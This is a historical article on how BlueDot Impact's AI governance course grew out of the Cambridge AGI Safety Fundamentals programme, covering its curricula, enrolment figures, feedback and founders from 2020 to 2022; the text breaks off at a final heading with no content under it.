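# How BlueDot Impact's AI Governance Course Began: The Governance Track of AGI Safety Fundamentals

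## From a Cambridge reading group to an online course, 2020 to summer 2021

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity. More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Its AI governance course began as a branch of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a programme of set readings and weekly small-group discussions that the effective altruism group in Cambridge, UK, started in January 2021. At first AGISF dealt almost entirely with technical research, and only one week, near the end, covered governance.

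Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. AI alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Richard Ngo, who compiled AGISF's first curriculum, warned readers of a later curriculum that alignment work was often more speculative than research in other fields because it dealt with systems that did not yet exist. AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

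Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. By 2020 they had promoted AI safety for years, arguing that very few people were working on it given how large the problem might be. They had persuaded a fair number of people but had little to offer them next. Some of these people came to EA Cambridge, the movement's local group.

Most of what follows comes from the organisers. Dewi Erwan, who ran the first two rounds, wrote a long account of them in late 2021. Jamie Bernardi, who later took over the AI safety course, wrote down his memories after the release of ChatGPT. The two accounts disagree in places, and Erwan's is usually more reliable because it is earlier and more detailed.

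### The trouble with the reading group

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group, so everyone curious about the subject went to it. Members read a paper or a blog post and met to talk about it. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, the technique of training a program on data rather than writing out its rules.

Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. Even the regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge. Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who ran the group for a time, remembered low attendance.

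Learning alone was slow too. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, but beginners had no way to tell foundational posts from poorly thought-out ones. The other suggestion was to talk to researchers, which took up their time and put off anyone afraid of asking a foolish question. Erwan compared the situation to a physicist telling everybody to take up quantum physics when no university teaches it. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) wrote that it had taken him four years to get to the front of the field.

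### Ngo's curriculum and the first round

The course came out of a conversation between Erwan and Ngo in November 2020 about the state of the discussion group. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) records that Erwan was at some point executive director of EA Cambridge. Bernardi recalled that Ngo was a PhD student at Cambridge working on the foundations of the alignment problem. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that covered the subject in a sensible order. Bernardi remembered the aim as an onboarding course for the reading group, but in Erwan's account Ngo was thinking of people beyond Cambridge from the start.

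That year, Ngo had already tried to address the shortage of introductions by publishing *AGI Safety from First Principles*, an essay arguing that AGI could be dangerous. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo said that few short, compelling explanations of the alignment problem existed for people who knew machine learning, and that writing them "was nobody's job for a while". Ngo told AXRP that the course was meant to make the core ideas of alignment "as accessible as possible". Ngo chose the readings by asking what would have been most useful to Ngo as a beginner, and took the format from the introductory programmes that EA groups already ran at universities.

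For the curriculum's first trial, Erwan and Ngo wrote to leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, and ten signed up. They met for seven weeks between January and March 2021 in two discussion groups of five, which the organisers called cohorts. Ngo led one and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. The trial tested the readings and trained the ten as facilitators, so that they could lead cohort discussions in later rounds.

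*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated document that another group adapted from an early Cambridge syllabus, gives a rough idea of the material, though that group may have changed it. The list starts with what AGI is and how an AI system might develop unintended goals. It then covers threats and technical remedies for several weeks. Governance comes in the eighth and last week, "AGI safety in context", which has two required readings: an article on types of AI risk and fourteen pages of a governance research agenda. An optional exercise was to consider where humanity had handled nuclear weapons or pandemics better or worse than one might have expected.

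At least one participant in the first round had assumed that any superintelligent system would single-mindedly pursue a goal, and learned from a section of Ngo's essay that this is not necessarily true. Ngo heavily revised the curriculum before running it again.

### The summer 2021 round

Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 and got around five times as many, though the exact number is uncertain. Erwan gave 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later recalled 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might explain part of the demand, because people stuck at home were looking for things to do online.

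Bernardi gave a different account of the move online, which cannot be quite right. He said Erwan had tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and was preparing a larger one there when the pandemic began, and only then opened applications to the world. But the pandemic reached Britain in early 2020, months before the conversation with Ngo, and the first round already included group leaders from several countries. Bernardi's "couple of groups" are probably the two cohorts of early 2021, which he remembered as happening a year earlier.

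A third chronology, on BlueDot Impact's website, lists only "reading groups" in 2021 and a "first AI safety course" in 2022, omitting both 2021 rounds. In an AXRP episode released in March 2022, Ngo said the third set of participants was then going through the course, which matches Erwan's account.

The organisers accepted 168 people, limited partly by the number of facilitators they could find. Erwan thought members of a cohort should have roughly the same background, so the organisers ranked everyone by their knowledge of AI safety, their machine learning skills and their career stage. They then took participants in batches of fifteen, gave each batch three facilitators of similar standing and asked everyone when they were free. For each batch, a program by Thomas Woodside, one of Erwan's helpers, found three meeting times that worked and split the participants into three cohorts of five.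 The polling website caused a good deal of trouble because it mixed up the days for people outside British time and showed participants in India only one hour of each day.

The round began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for those who needed it. In each of the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and then joined a 90-minute video call with their cohort and its facilitator, who had a guide with prompts for each session. That October, Ngo published a revised syllabus for the next round. Its weekly topics are listed below, and the summer version was probably similar.

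| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Introduction to machine learning |
| 1 | What AGI is, and when it might arrive |
| 2 | How AI systems could acquire goals that people did not intend |
| 3 | How such systems could cause a catastrophe, and types of solution |
| 4 | Training AI on human examples and feedback |
| 5 | Breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check |
| 6 | Studying the inner workings of neural networks; mathematical theories of agents |
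| 7 | AI governance |
| 8 (some weeks later) | Presentation of projects |

In the summer a few cohorts with an interest in policy swapped the last three weeks of technical reading for governance texts.

After the seventh week, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a capstone project they chose, and then discuss it with others. The organisers also put on five talks by researchers, which drew around 30 people each, and two online socials, which drew about ten. Of the 28 facilitators, five led two cohorts and only three specialised in policy or governance.

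### What participants said about it

About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of their discussions. Bernardi compared the programme's completion rate, which he put at 75 to 80% over the years, with roughly 20% for large open online courses. The comparison somewhat favours AGISF, because its participants had applied, been accepted and committed their time to four or five other people, whereas anyone can enrol in an open course. Still, the weekly meetings seem to have worked as the organisers hoped. Many participants said that the pressure to finish the readings before each meeting was one of the main benefits.

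By mid-November 83 people had filled in the feedback form. They gave these average scores out of ten:

| Part of the programme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Willingness to recommend it to a friend | 8.5 |
| Facilitator | 8.4 |
| Discussions | 7.8 |
| Speaker events | 7.8 |
| Readings | 7.5 |
| Capstone project | 6.6 |
| Exercises | 5.7 |

The exercises did badly because facilitators rarely brought them up, so most people skipped them. Many of the low marks for the capstone came from people who had never completed a project. Others wanted more time, or early feedback on whether their idea was good. Some found the readings too abstract and asked for more about current machine learning.

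Participants also finished still confused about several central ideas, including the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of writing down a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem that a system trained on a good objective may still learn to pursue something else. Both come up in the second week of the syllabus, so the confusion was not due to people tiring towards the end.

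Of the respondents, 42% said the course had left them more worried about AI, 5% said less worried, and 49% reported no change. Their median age was 24, and 82% were men.

The figure that looks most like a measure of impact is respondents' likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety, which they put on average at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. This is weak evidence. Only about half of the participants answered, and people who had dropped out or lost interest were presumably less likely to do so. The form also asked for both numbers after the course, so the 57.5% relies on respondents' memories of their earlier attitudes. Erwan did this deliberately, reasoning that applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get a place. That is a sensible worry, but people who have just studied a subject for weeks may well remember having been less keen on it than they were. There was also no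 comparison group, and some of these applicants would surely have moved further into the field that summer without any course.

Facilitators guessed that an average of 1.5 people in each cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety, though only 15 of the 28 facilitators answered. Erwan knew of participants who later got jobs at AI laboratories or won scholarships, but did not say how many.

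Erwan acknowledged that a few cohorts had lost all their participants. The application form had asked vague, open questions, and the organisers had probably rejected good candidates who wrote short answers. Erwan, who had done most of the work alone, listed the lack of a proper team as the first mistake. Bernardi, who had been doing independent research in Cambridge, began running the course later that year.

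### Two objections, and an earlier attempt that failed

Bernardi recalled that some researchers in the field thought such a course unnecessary. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi agreed that people willing to work everything out from the sources probably did make good researchers, and that there was little sense in teaching large numbers when so few openings existed for them afterwards. But he argued that even very able people waste time assembling a reading list and may never come across the most important texts. He added that a growing field would at some point need more people than the self-taught route could supply, and that a public syllabus lets outsiders see what is missing or wrong. Some of the summer's feedback supports his point about time, including a comment from one participant who reckoned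 that the course had saved a year or two of occasional reading. However, Erwan selected that comment, so it is not evidence of how common the experience was.

Others feared that the course would do harm by drawing attention to AGI. Few people took the idea seriously before ChatGPT, and a student who learned how powerful AGI might be could decide to help build it. Bernardi thought this concern was reasonable. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. Later they also argued that everyone had heard of AGI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a course could draw little extra attention to it. In 2021, they had only the applicants' stated intentions to go on. Bernardi admitted that some critics remained unconvinced, but he and his colleagues judged the risk worth taking.

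Doubts about whether the field needed a course had already counted against an earlier project. *Road To AI Safety Excellence* describes the initiative of that name (RAISE) as an effort to bring more researchers into AI safety, mainly through an online course. According to its founder's *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 volunteers signed up to write material, but most did not show up consistently. The project turned to paid staff, but never had more than two months' money in hand until the team moved into the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on such projects. After about two years, a major AI safety organisation stopped supporting RAISE and a grant-making fund turned down an application. An insider told the founder that the field needed better research more than it needed more people. RAISE closed in June 2019.

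In November 2021 the founder added a note to the top of *RAISE post-mortem*, asking why the Cambridge course was succeeding where RAISE had not. Money and seniority did not seem to be the main reason. "They're simply using existing materials instead of creating their own," the founder wrote, perplexed that nobody at RAISE had thought of it. Ngo, whom the founder had thanked for helping RAISE, was also puzzled that he hadn't suggested it.

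The explanation is partly convincing, since RAISE spent most of its two years producing lessons, whereas Ngo had a syllabus ready within a few months. But the founder may have been too quick to set aside the question of who was involved. When Leong (2019) asked an online forum *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, a commenter named Habryka replied that the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach. The founder's own account supports this, describing a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare and little technical understanding of the subject. Picking thirty texts out of several hundred takes someone who has read them and can judge them, and in Cambridge Ngo had offered to do it.

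Ngo explained that the course started from a particular group of people with a particular problem, and the organisers built the smallest thing that would solve it.

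## Why governance became a separate course, and who wrote it

When the summer 2021 round began, AGISF had one week on governance and a short alternative reading list for the few cohorts that wanted more. By 29 November the organisers had released an eight-week governance curriculum for the round starting in January 2022. They gave several reasons for having a governance track, mostly in forum posts and on the application form. They did not explain why the track grew so much in one autumn, and the evidence about that is indirect.

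### The last week of the alignment course

In the syllabus Ngo published on 20 October 2021, governance took up week 7, the last week before the projects. Ngo set four core readings, estimated to take about two hours.

Participants started with *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Allan Dafoe's overview of the field and how it might matter. Dafoe presented much of the work as field-building, or bringing people into a field and preparing them for it. On this view, research done now is useful partly because it produces experts who can advise when important decisions come up.

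Ngo then offered a different view of governance, from Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Clifton was concerned with failures of cooperation, in which parties end up in conflict even though an agreement would have left them all better off. In this view, governance is largely an attempt to prevent such failures.

The shortest text was *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded BlueDot Impact. Ngo included it because Muehlhauser had identified some useful work in a field that was still young.

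The longest reading was *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what will come out. Most technologies so far have been useful or at least survivable, but a future one might be catastrophic. Ngo allowed an hour for this essay, nearly half of the week's reading time, and told participants to stop where Bostrom turns to preventive policing. The argument applies to any dangerous technology, so much of the reading in the only governance week was not specifically about AI.

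Ngo seems to have changed the governance week considerably during 2021. In *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which is based on an earlier syllabus, Bostrom's essay and Clifton's agenda are optional, and neither Dafoe's overview nor Muehlhauser's article appears in the governance week. That week's two required texts are not among Ngo's core readings in October. The earlier week was also broader, covering how to prepare for a future in which artificial minds play a major role. One optional reading was about sharing the world with digital minds, and another proposed a way for AI companies to distribute very large profits.

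One summer participant complained that some of the governance material, such as a governance research agenda, seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions and to convey little actual knowledge. The agenda was probably that of GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. The early list took its pages on AI politics from that document. The complaint is reasonable as a criticism of a course that gives beginners such a document and has only a week for the whole subject, though it is a little unfair to the agenda itself, which is meant to list open questions. Another participant was struck by how little work anyone had done in some areas of governance and safety, which suggests that the choice of text was only part of the problem.

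Both comments come from a selection Erwan made, so they do not show what most participants thought. There is also no sign that Ngo dropped the agenda because of the complaint.

### Three weeks for those who asked

The first expansion was the summer option. Erwan attributed it to "some demand for an AI governance track" but didn't say how many people had asked for one.

Probably few people took it. If the three facilitators who specialised in policy or governance led all the governance cohorts, and each led one or two, there were three to six cohorts with roughly 15 to 30 people in total.

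In the autumn the organisers still planned the same arrangement. They wrote on the application form for the January round that they were "hoping to have an AI governance track", in which participants would spend some weeks on governance instead of technical work. A reader quoted this under Ngo's October post and asked what the readings would be. The reply was that the list was not final, but that a rough version would replace weeks 5 to 7.

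This exchange must have taken place between 20 October, when Ngo published the post, and 29 November, when someone added a link to the new governance curriculum beneath it. At that stage, governance participants would still have spent four weeks on Ngo's alignment readings, then skipped the single governance week and two weeks of more technical material, and read about governance for three weeks.

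The two plans probably overlapped for a while. In an account that includes feedback received up to mid-November, Erwan wrote that the organisers still had to finish "the new governance curriculum" with help from governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme on threats to humanity's survival. Someone at Stanford may have been writing the long version while the organisers in Cambridge kept the rough list as a backup.

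### The reasons the organisers gave

Demand was the reason for the summer option and presumably still mattered in the autumn, but it was not especially strong. Erwan's list of what the field still needed included training people in machine learning, with governance next to it in brackets with a question mark.

The organisers also had a different audience in mind for the governance track. Ngo expected the alignment course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, although the curriculum was meant to be accessible to others. On the application form, the organisers wrote that the governance track would likely suit people from a broader range of academic backgrounds. A lawyer or an economist could in principle have followed Ngo's course, but would have had to work through three weeks of technical methods before reaching anything close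 to their own work.

Erwan linked the two tracks to different careers. The alignment track was for people with a mathematical or computing background who were considering technical research, and the governance track was for people considering a career in policy or governance. The difference in careers is a stronger reason for a full course than the difference in background. Someone with no mathematics who was merely curious about AI risk could have used an easier version of Ngo's syllabus, but someone deciding whether to work in policy needed to learn what people in that field do.

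*AI Governance Course*, the organisers' launch post for the new curriculum, makes the most general argument. It says that the field of transformative AI governance had "no scalable introduction" that combined breadth and depth with context, accountability and information about careers. Transformative AI is a common term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. "Scalable" presumably meant that many people could use the introduction without each of them taking up an expert's time. The post adds that even a few of these qualities could be difficult to find in one place, but describes the evidence for this as anecdotal.

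Other evidence mostly supports the author. Around the same time, a researcher who collected reading lists on AI governance knew of no standard textbook or online course, though there were some in-person courses that might have been good. The researcher was surprised by how many reading lists there were. The collection has more than fifteen entries, including a guide by Dafoe and the syllabus of an Oxford reading group from spring 2020. A beginner therefore had too many suggestions about what to read and little to show which was best, much as beginners in alignment had the whole Alignment Forum to choose from.

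A new curriculum alone would have been another reading list. The Cambridge programme could add weekly meetings, which many summer participants had credited with keeping them reading.

### Pressures they did not mention

Several other things probably made a separate course more attractive, though the organisers did not give them as reasons.

One problem was the summer's method of ranking people to form cohorts, which works well enough when everybody is heading towards technical research. An experienced civil servant who could not program would have ranked near the top for career stage and near the bottom for machine learning, so it is hard to say which cohort would have suited them. Facilitators generally told Erwan that matching people's expertise was important, which separate tracks would have made easier.

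The shortage of governance facilitators may also partly explain why governance became a separate course. Most cohorts must have discussed week 7 with someone whose main interest was technical. Putting the governance participants together let the few specialists teach the people who most wanted to learn from them. But an eight-week governance course needed facilitators who knew the subject for all eight weeks, and the organisers already expected the supply of expert facilitators to be the main limit on the next round.

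EA Cambridge was also getting used to starting new courses. Erwan wrote that AGISF had inspired similar programmes on alternative proteins, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security, all at various stages of development. A second course on AI was a smaller step than these because it could share AGISF's application system and name.

Some participants had also wanted more on strategy, including when transformative AI might arrive, what sort of people the problem needed, and how to get them into useful positions. One participant finished the summer less confident that aligning a single AI system with a single user would be enough, and more worried about incentives and problems at the scale of society. Ngo's syllabus had little on these concerns outside week 7.

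There was also a case against separating the two subjects. The researcher who collected the reading lists ranked them roughly by usefulness to someone in effective altruism who wanted to learn about AI governance, and put Ngo's September curriculum first, ahead of every list devoted to governance. Mauricio Baker, who had compiled one of those lists, suggested that readers might also want a technical syllabus, such as *Technical AI Safety Reading List*. Baker had "a vague sense" that such material helped with understanding AI safety in general, and thought this seemed helpful for governance.

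The plan for three replacement weeks would have given everyone that technical grounding. Once the curriculum was separate, its writers had to decide how much of the alignment argument to include and what to cut to make room for it.

### Baker and the Stanford group

Richard Ngo designed the alignment curriculum, but other people did most of the work on the governance one. When EA Cambridge advertised for facilitators on 6 December 2021, it credited the governance curriculum to SERI organisers "in collaboration with Richard". EA Cambridge ran the programme with help from leaders of AI safety groups elsewhere. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was by then on OpenAI's policy team, so he had a professional interest in both subjects.

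Erwan singled out one of the Stanford contributors, thanking "Mauricio" for working so hard on the curriculum. This is almost certainly Mauricio Baker. The collection of reading lists credits Baker with a governance list made for SERI in summer 2021, and it is unlikely that two people named Mauricio were compiling governance readings for the same initiative in the same year. Baker probably also wrote the first-person post launching the course.

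For the SERI list, Baker drew on suggestions by Ashwin Acharya and a draft from the effective altruism group in Oxford. Baker had already made another syllabus on the same topics, which is probably an unsigned, unfinished document from 2021. That document draws on recommendations from Acharya, an Oxford reading group and someone called Felipe, and a note at the top advises readers to use a newer version because this one is "not that good".

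The unfinished syllabus cannot stand in for the curriculum of January 2022, but it does give an idea of what a longer treatment of governance could include. It begins with the same overview by Dafoe that Ngo used, and then goes on to subjects that Ngo's single week had no space for:

- **Forecasting.** Readers start with a survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Next comes an analysis by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who found that the computing power used to train leading AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They took this as a reason to expect drastic improvements soon. The following text is a reply by Ben Garfinkel, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend.
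- **China.** Jeffrey Ding compares Chinese and American abilities in AI and argues that China is not about to overtake the United States. Gregory Allen reports on the views and strategy of China's leaders.
- **Present and future risks.** Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue against dividing concerns about AI into near-term and long-term ones. An optional article covers the European Union's proposed AI regulation, as an example of a law that might constrain later choices.
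- **American public opinion.** Baobao Zhang and Dafoe report a survey of 2,000 Americans, and Zhang discusses what public opinion might mean for the regulation of facial recognition, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons.

The rest of the syllabus is marked "in flux". Even unfinished, the syllabus addresses part of the summer participant's complaint. Its survey results, measurements and a disagreement over how to interpret them give a discussion group more to work with than a list of open questions would.

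This material may also explain how the plan grew from three weeks to eight so quickly. By the autumn Baker had already been through the governance literature at least twice, and so was in much the same position as Ngo had been with alignment a year earlier. Nobody involved gave this as the reason, but it fits the dates better than a sudden rise in demand would.

### The course as announced

The organisers called the new course AI Governance Fundamentals and treated it as the governance track of AGISF. Like the alignment track, it dealt mainly with long-term risks. The advertisement for facilitators specified knowledge of "(long-term) governance", so an expert in data protection law, for example, would not necessarily have qualified.

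*AI Governance Course* described an 11-week online course with eight weeks of readings, facilitated group discussions, talks by speakers and a four-week capstone project. The eight weeks and the four weeks add up to twelve. The project may have begun during the last week of readings. Or the eight weeks may have included an optional introductory week, as Ngo's "8 weeks of readings" did, which would leave seven weeks of discussion and four of project work. One of the figures may also be a mistake.

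The author expected the course to take two to four hours a week, which was probably optimistic for anyone who meant to do all the reading. In the summer round, participants who returned the feedback form reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week.

To find enough facilitators, EA Cambridge offered £800 to each person who led a cohort in either track. At the advertised four hours a week for eight weeks, this came to £25 an hour. Erwan didn't want anyone with the right knowledge to turn down the work for financial reasons, though facilitators could also give the money away. Applicants needed to know at least half of the readings or concepts in one of the two curricula and be able to summarise them for participants. The summer facilitators had known somewhat more than this. The 15 who answered Erwan's survey had already read 68% of the core texts on average. Applicants did not need experience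 leading discussions, since the organisers offered training and a weekly guide with prompts.

The original post outlined the curriculum, but its author later removed the outline because major changes to the course had left it largely out of date. The full version was in a separate, hard-to-find document, which one returning reader eventually reached through a link in a footnote.

The first responses were friendly. One person offered to turn the readings into a podcast, and another noted that some were under copyright. When a prospective applicant asked whether the course would run again the following year, the author said it would probably run at least once a year, but did not want to promise anything before seeing how the first version went. The author suggested that anyone considering a career change start on the most interesting readings right away, because waiting for the next round could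 delay them by about six months.

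## The 2022 round and the founding of BlueDot Impact

The third round of AGISF ran from January to March 2022. It was the first with two full tracks and the last that EA Cambridge ran. That August, three people who had worked on the Cambridge courses founded BlueDot Impact to take them over.

### Finding facilitators and forming cohorts

Applications for both tracks closed on 15 December 2021. EA Cambridge expected more applicants than in the summer and so needed more facilitators. The organisers gave inconsistent estimates of the work required for the £800 fee. EA Cambridge's advertisement gave about four hours a week, or £25 an hour, but a note dated 10 December on Ngo's post, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, gave two to three hours a week, or £33 to £50 an hour.

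Even with the money, the organisers struggled to find enough good facilitators. BlueDot Impact recalled in 2024 that they had sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking if they were interested or could recommend someone. This account concerns the alignment track, but finding facilitators for governance was probably no easier, since the field had few specialists.

Cohorts met online by default, or in person where enough participants lived in the same region. It is unclear how many groups met in person. The organisers thought local versions were better for making connections, and by August they wanted to package their system so that local groups could run the course themselves.

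Bernardi, writing as Jamie B, described that system on 26 August 2022 in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (2022), an advertisement for someone who could improve the software, which was built largely from ready-made tools. An online database held the records and connected to the team's chat and calendar. Separate programs grouped people by background and then by free time, much as in the summer, but in batches of about 50. Cohorts now had around six participants. The program that compared backgrounds did not work inside the database, and the engineer who had helped build the system was leaving.

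According to BlueDot Impact's 2024 account, the organisers had little idea what happened once the cohorts began to meet. They could not see who had done the readings, and most facilitators ignored the form for reporting attendance. The discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. BlueDot Impact was writing to show how much its courses had improved, so it had some reason to make 2022 sound bad. Still, if it is right about attendance, the completion rate of 75 to 80% that Bernardi gives over the years cannot be based on good data for this round.

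### How many people took part

In the August advertisement, Bernardi wrote that AGISF had grown from 15 to 230 to 520 participants over its three rounds. The first two figures are higher than those in earlier accounts, which give twelve people in the first round and 196 in the summer round, even with facilitators included. Bernardi elsewhere remembered 230 as the number of summer applicants, so he may have compared applicants in one round with participants in another. The program did grow, but these figures are too inconsistent to show exactly how much.

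Several other numbers exist for the 2022 round:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | Participants in the third round | Bernardi, August 2022 |
| 450 | Applications to the alignment track | BlueDot Impact, 2024 |
| 342 | Offers of a place on the alignment track | BlueDot Impact, 2024 |
| 400 | Participants in the "first AI safety course" | BlueDot Impact, 2026 |

The organisers do not seem to have published a separate count for the governance track. Subtracting the 342 offers from Bernardi's 520 would not give a reliable figure, because Bernardi may have included facilitators or counted applicants again. The 400 does not help either, because it may be a rounded total for the alignment track and its facilitators. In groups of six, 342 people would need 57 facilitators, making 399 in all, but the match could be a coincidence.

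The timeline on BlueDot Impact's website omits the governance track and dates the expansion into AI governance to 2023. That date may be right for BlueDot Impact as an organisation, which did not exist when the 2022 track ran, but it is a year late for the course itself.

### The study of the alignment track

According to the index on BlueDot Impact's *Blog*, Erwan published a study on 20 May 2024 of what participants in the 2022 alignment track did afterwards. It appeared a month later on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024).

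The study covers the 342 people who received offers. Their application forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. From these, BlueDot Impact judged that 18 people, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they got their places. It then searched all 342 people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and also surveyed alumni in January 2024. It found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

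Erwan gave the new share as 37% in both the headline and the text, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The difference is unimportant, and Erwan may have used a slightly different total.

To estimate how much of the increase the course caused, Erwan split the 105 people into two groups. Eighty-five had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had tentative plans for getting there. Erwan credited the course with helping them find useful jobs sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had either planned a different career or done no career planning. After comparing their forms with their later careers and survey answers, Erwan believed that "most of the 20" would not have been working in AI safety without the course. In the conclusion, however, all 20 count as people who would otherwise have done something else.

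Twenty people are about 6% of those who received offers, a more useful figure than the one in the headline. The track cost roughly £440 per student. If that applies to everyone who received an offer, the total was about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Facilitators' pay, at £800 for a group of six, would be less than a third of the total. This could be very good value if the 20 are doing useful work, but the calculation depends on Erwan's estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

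That estimate is difficult to check because the study had no comparison group. The organisers had turned down about 108 applicants and presumably still had their forms. Those applicants were probably weaker candidates on average, but comparing them with graduates would have given some idea of how many people entered the field in those two years without the course. Quite a few must have, since ChatGPT came out in the meantime and Erwan noted that graduates now had far more opportunities in AI safety.

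Because the attendance records are missing, BlueDot Impact could not have known how many of the 123 people it calls graduates of the course had attended regularly or even finished. But the 342 also includes anyone who accepted a place and never turned up, which lowers the percentage, and the online search may have missed people whose work left no public trace.

In the original headline, the share of participants "having an impact" rose from 5% to 37%. A forum commenter objected that people can have an impact without working on AI safety, and that working on AI safety does not guarantee one. The commenter liked the course overall but found the writing too close to marketing to trust. Another reader suggested leaving numbers out of the headline. Erwan kept the numbers but changed "having an impact" to "working on AI safety", which fairly describes what BlueDot Impact measured.

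None of this measures the governance track. BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published an equivalent study of the 2022 governance participants, and the only governance post in its blog index for March to October 2024 is about advertising. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* gives a total of more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, without separating the tracks.

The alignment result should not be assumed to apply to the governance track. Many alignment participants could program and could apply to research training schemes or AI companies. Someone who joined a ministry after the governance track would have entered a different job market and might not describe the work online as AI safety.

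The few anecdotes from 2022 don't fill the gap, because they leave out which track each participant took. In the August advertisement, Bernardi wrote that former participants had gone on to engineering jobs, independent research and a post at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Employers had also found candidates in a database of participants who had agreed to share their details. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made one job offer through the database, and Open Philanthropy made two, one of which led to a hire.

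### The work behind each round

In 2022 two people spent two weeks evaluating the alignment applications, and one person then worked full-time for three months on logistics. According to Bernardi, forming cohorts took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a programme. For 500 participants in groups of six, that is roughly two or three hours of staff time per group. After that, organisers spent five to ten hours a week moving people who could not make their usual session into a different cohort.

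This left little time for anything else. The organisers wanted to hold more events, such as meetings between PhD students on the course, and to let software engineers get advice from people already doing alignment research. They also wanted to run each programme at least one more time a year. Bernardi said the course's systems were a major reason they could not.

Demand kept growing. By late August, before the organisers had promoted the next round of AGISF through their usual channels, 650 people had registered interest in it. Bernardi compared this with the final number of applicants to "round 2", by which he must have meant the 2022 round, since the summer one had attracted fewer than 270. Some of the 650 would probably never have applied, because registering interest takes less effort than applying, but the organisers could reasonably expect another large round.

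They also ran a second large course, Alternative Protein Fundamentals, on substitutes for conventional meat and other animal products. Its second round had 400 participants. The course used the same systems as AGISF, so it had the same problems. Bernardi expected to add around ten more programmes in the coming years and to reach more than 5,000 people within one to five years. He based the 5,000 figure on two programmes of 200 participants each, running two and a half times a year. That is 1,000 people a year, so reaching 5,000 would have taken the full five years.

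The organisers needed money and engineers, but EA Cambridge could have hired engineers too, so this need alone does not explain why they left. Erwan said the team wanted to "focus solely on the courses". Bernardi, writing in 2023, attributed the decision to the sharp growth in demand. The two explanations are compatible, and there is no sign of a quarrel. By 2022 the courses took people from all over the world, most of whom would never visit Cambridge, so a local group was an odd place to run them from.

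The organisers may also have wanted some distance from the effective altruism label, although they did not give this as a reason. The announcement of BlueDot Impact appeared on the movement's own forum but mentioned neither effective altruism nor EA Cambridge. It presented the courses as help for people who had the skills to work on an important problem but needed support to change careers. Bernardi was looking for an engineer, and when a reader asked whether that person had to know about effective altruism, he said no.

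### The three founders

Dewi Erwan studied engineering at Durham University and completed a master's degree in risk there in September 2020, according to The Org's *Dewi E*. The conversation with Ngo that led to AGISF took place two months later. While leading EA Cambridge, Erwan also advised on biosecurity for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The notes for Hear This Idea's interview with Erwan, released on 30 November 2022, listed a BlueDot Impact course on catastrophic biological risks as "coming soon".

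Jamie Bernardi studied physics at St John's College, Cambridge, graduated in 2019 and spent two years at Audio Analytic, a local start-up, where he wrote algorithms that recognised sounds such as breaking glass and barking dogs. During the pandemic he also worked part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They designed a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which makes worst-case assumptions and requests human help when its next action might cause harm.

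Bernardi then applied for a grant to work on the algorithm full-time and left Audio Analytic, hoping to later do a PhD in AI safety. When he took on Erwan's AI safety course in 2021, he planned to continue his research alongside it, but the courses soon became his main focus.

Much less is known about what Will Saunter did before BlueDot Impact. He entered St John's in 2017, two years after Bernardi, and they later flew to San Francisco together to meet people working on AI and alternative proteins. Since Bernardi was responsible for AI, Saunter may have been working on the proteins course.

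### The grant, the founding and the name

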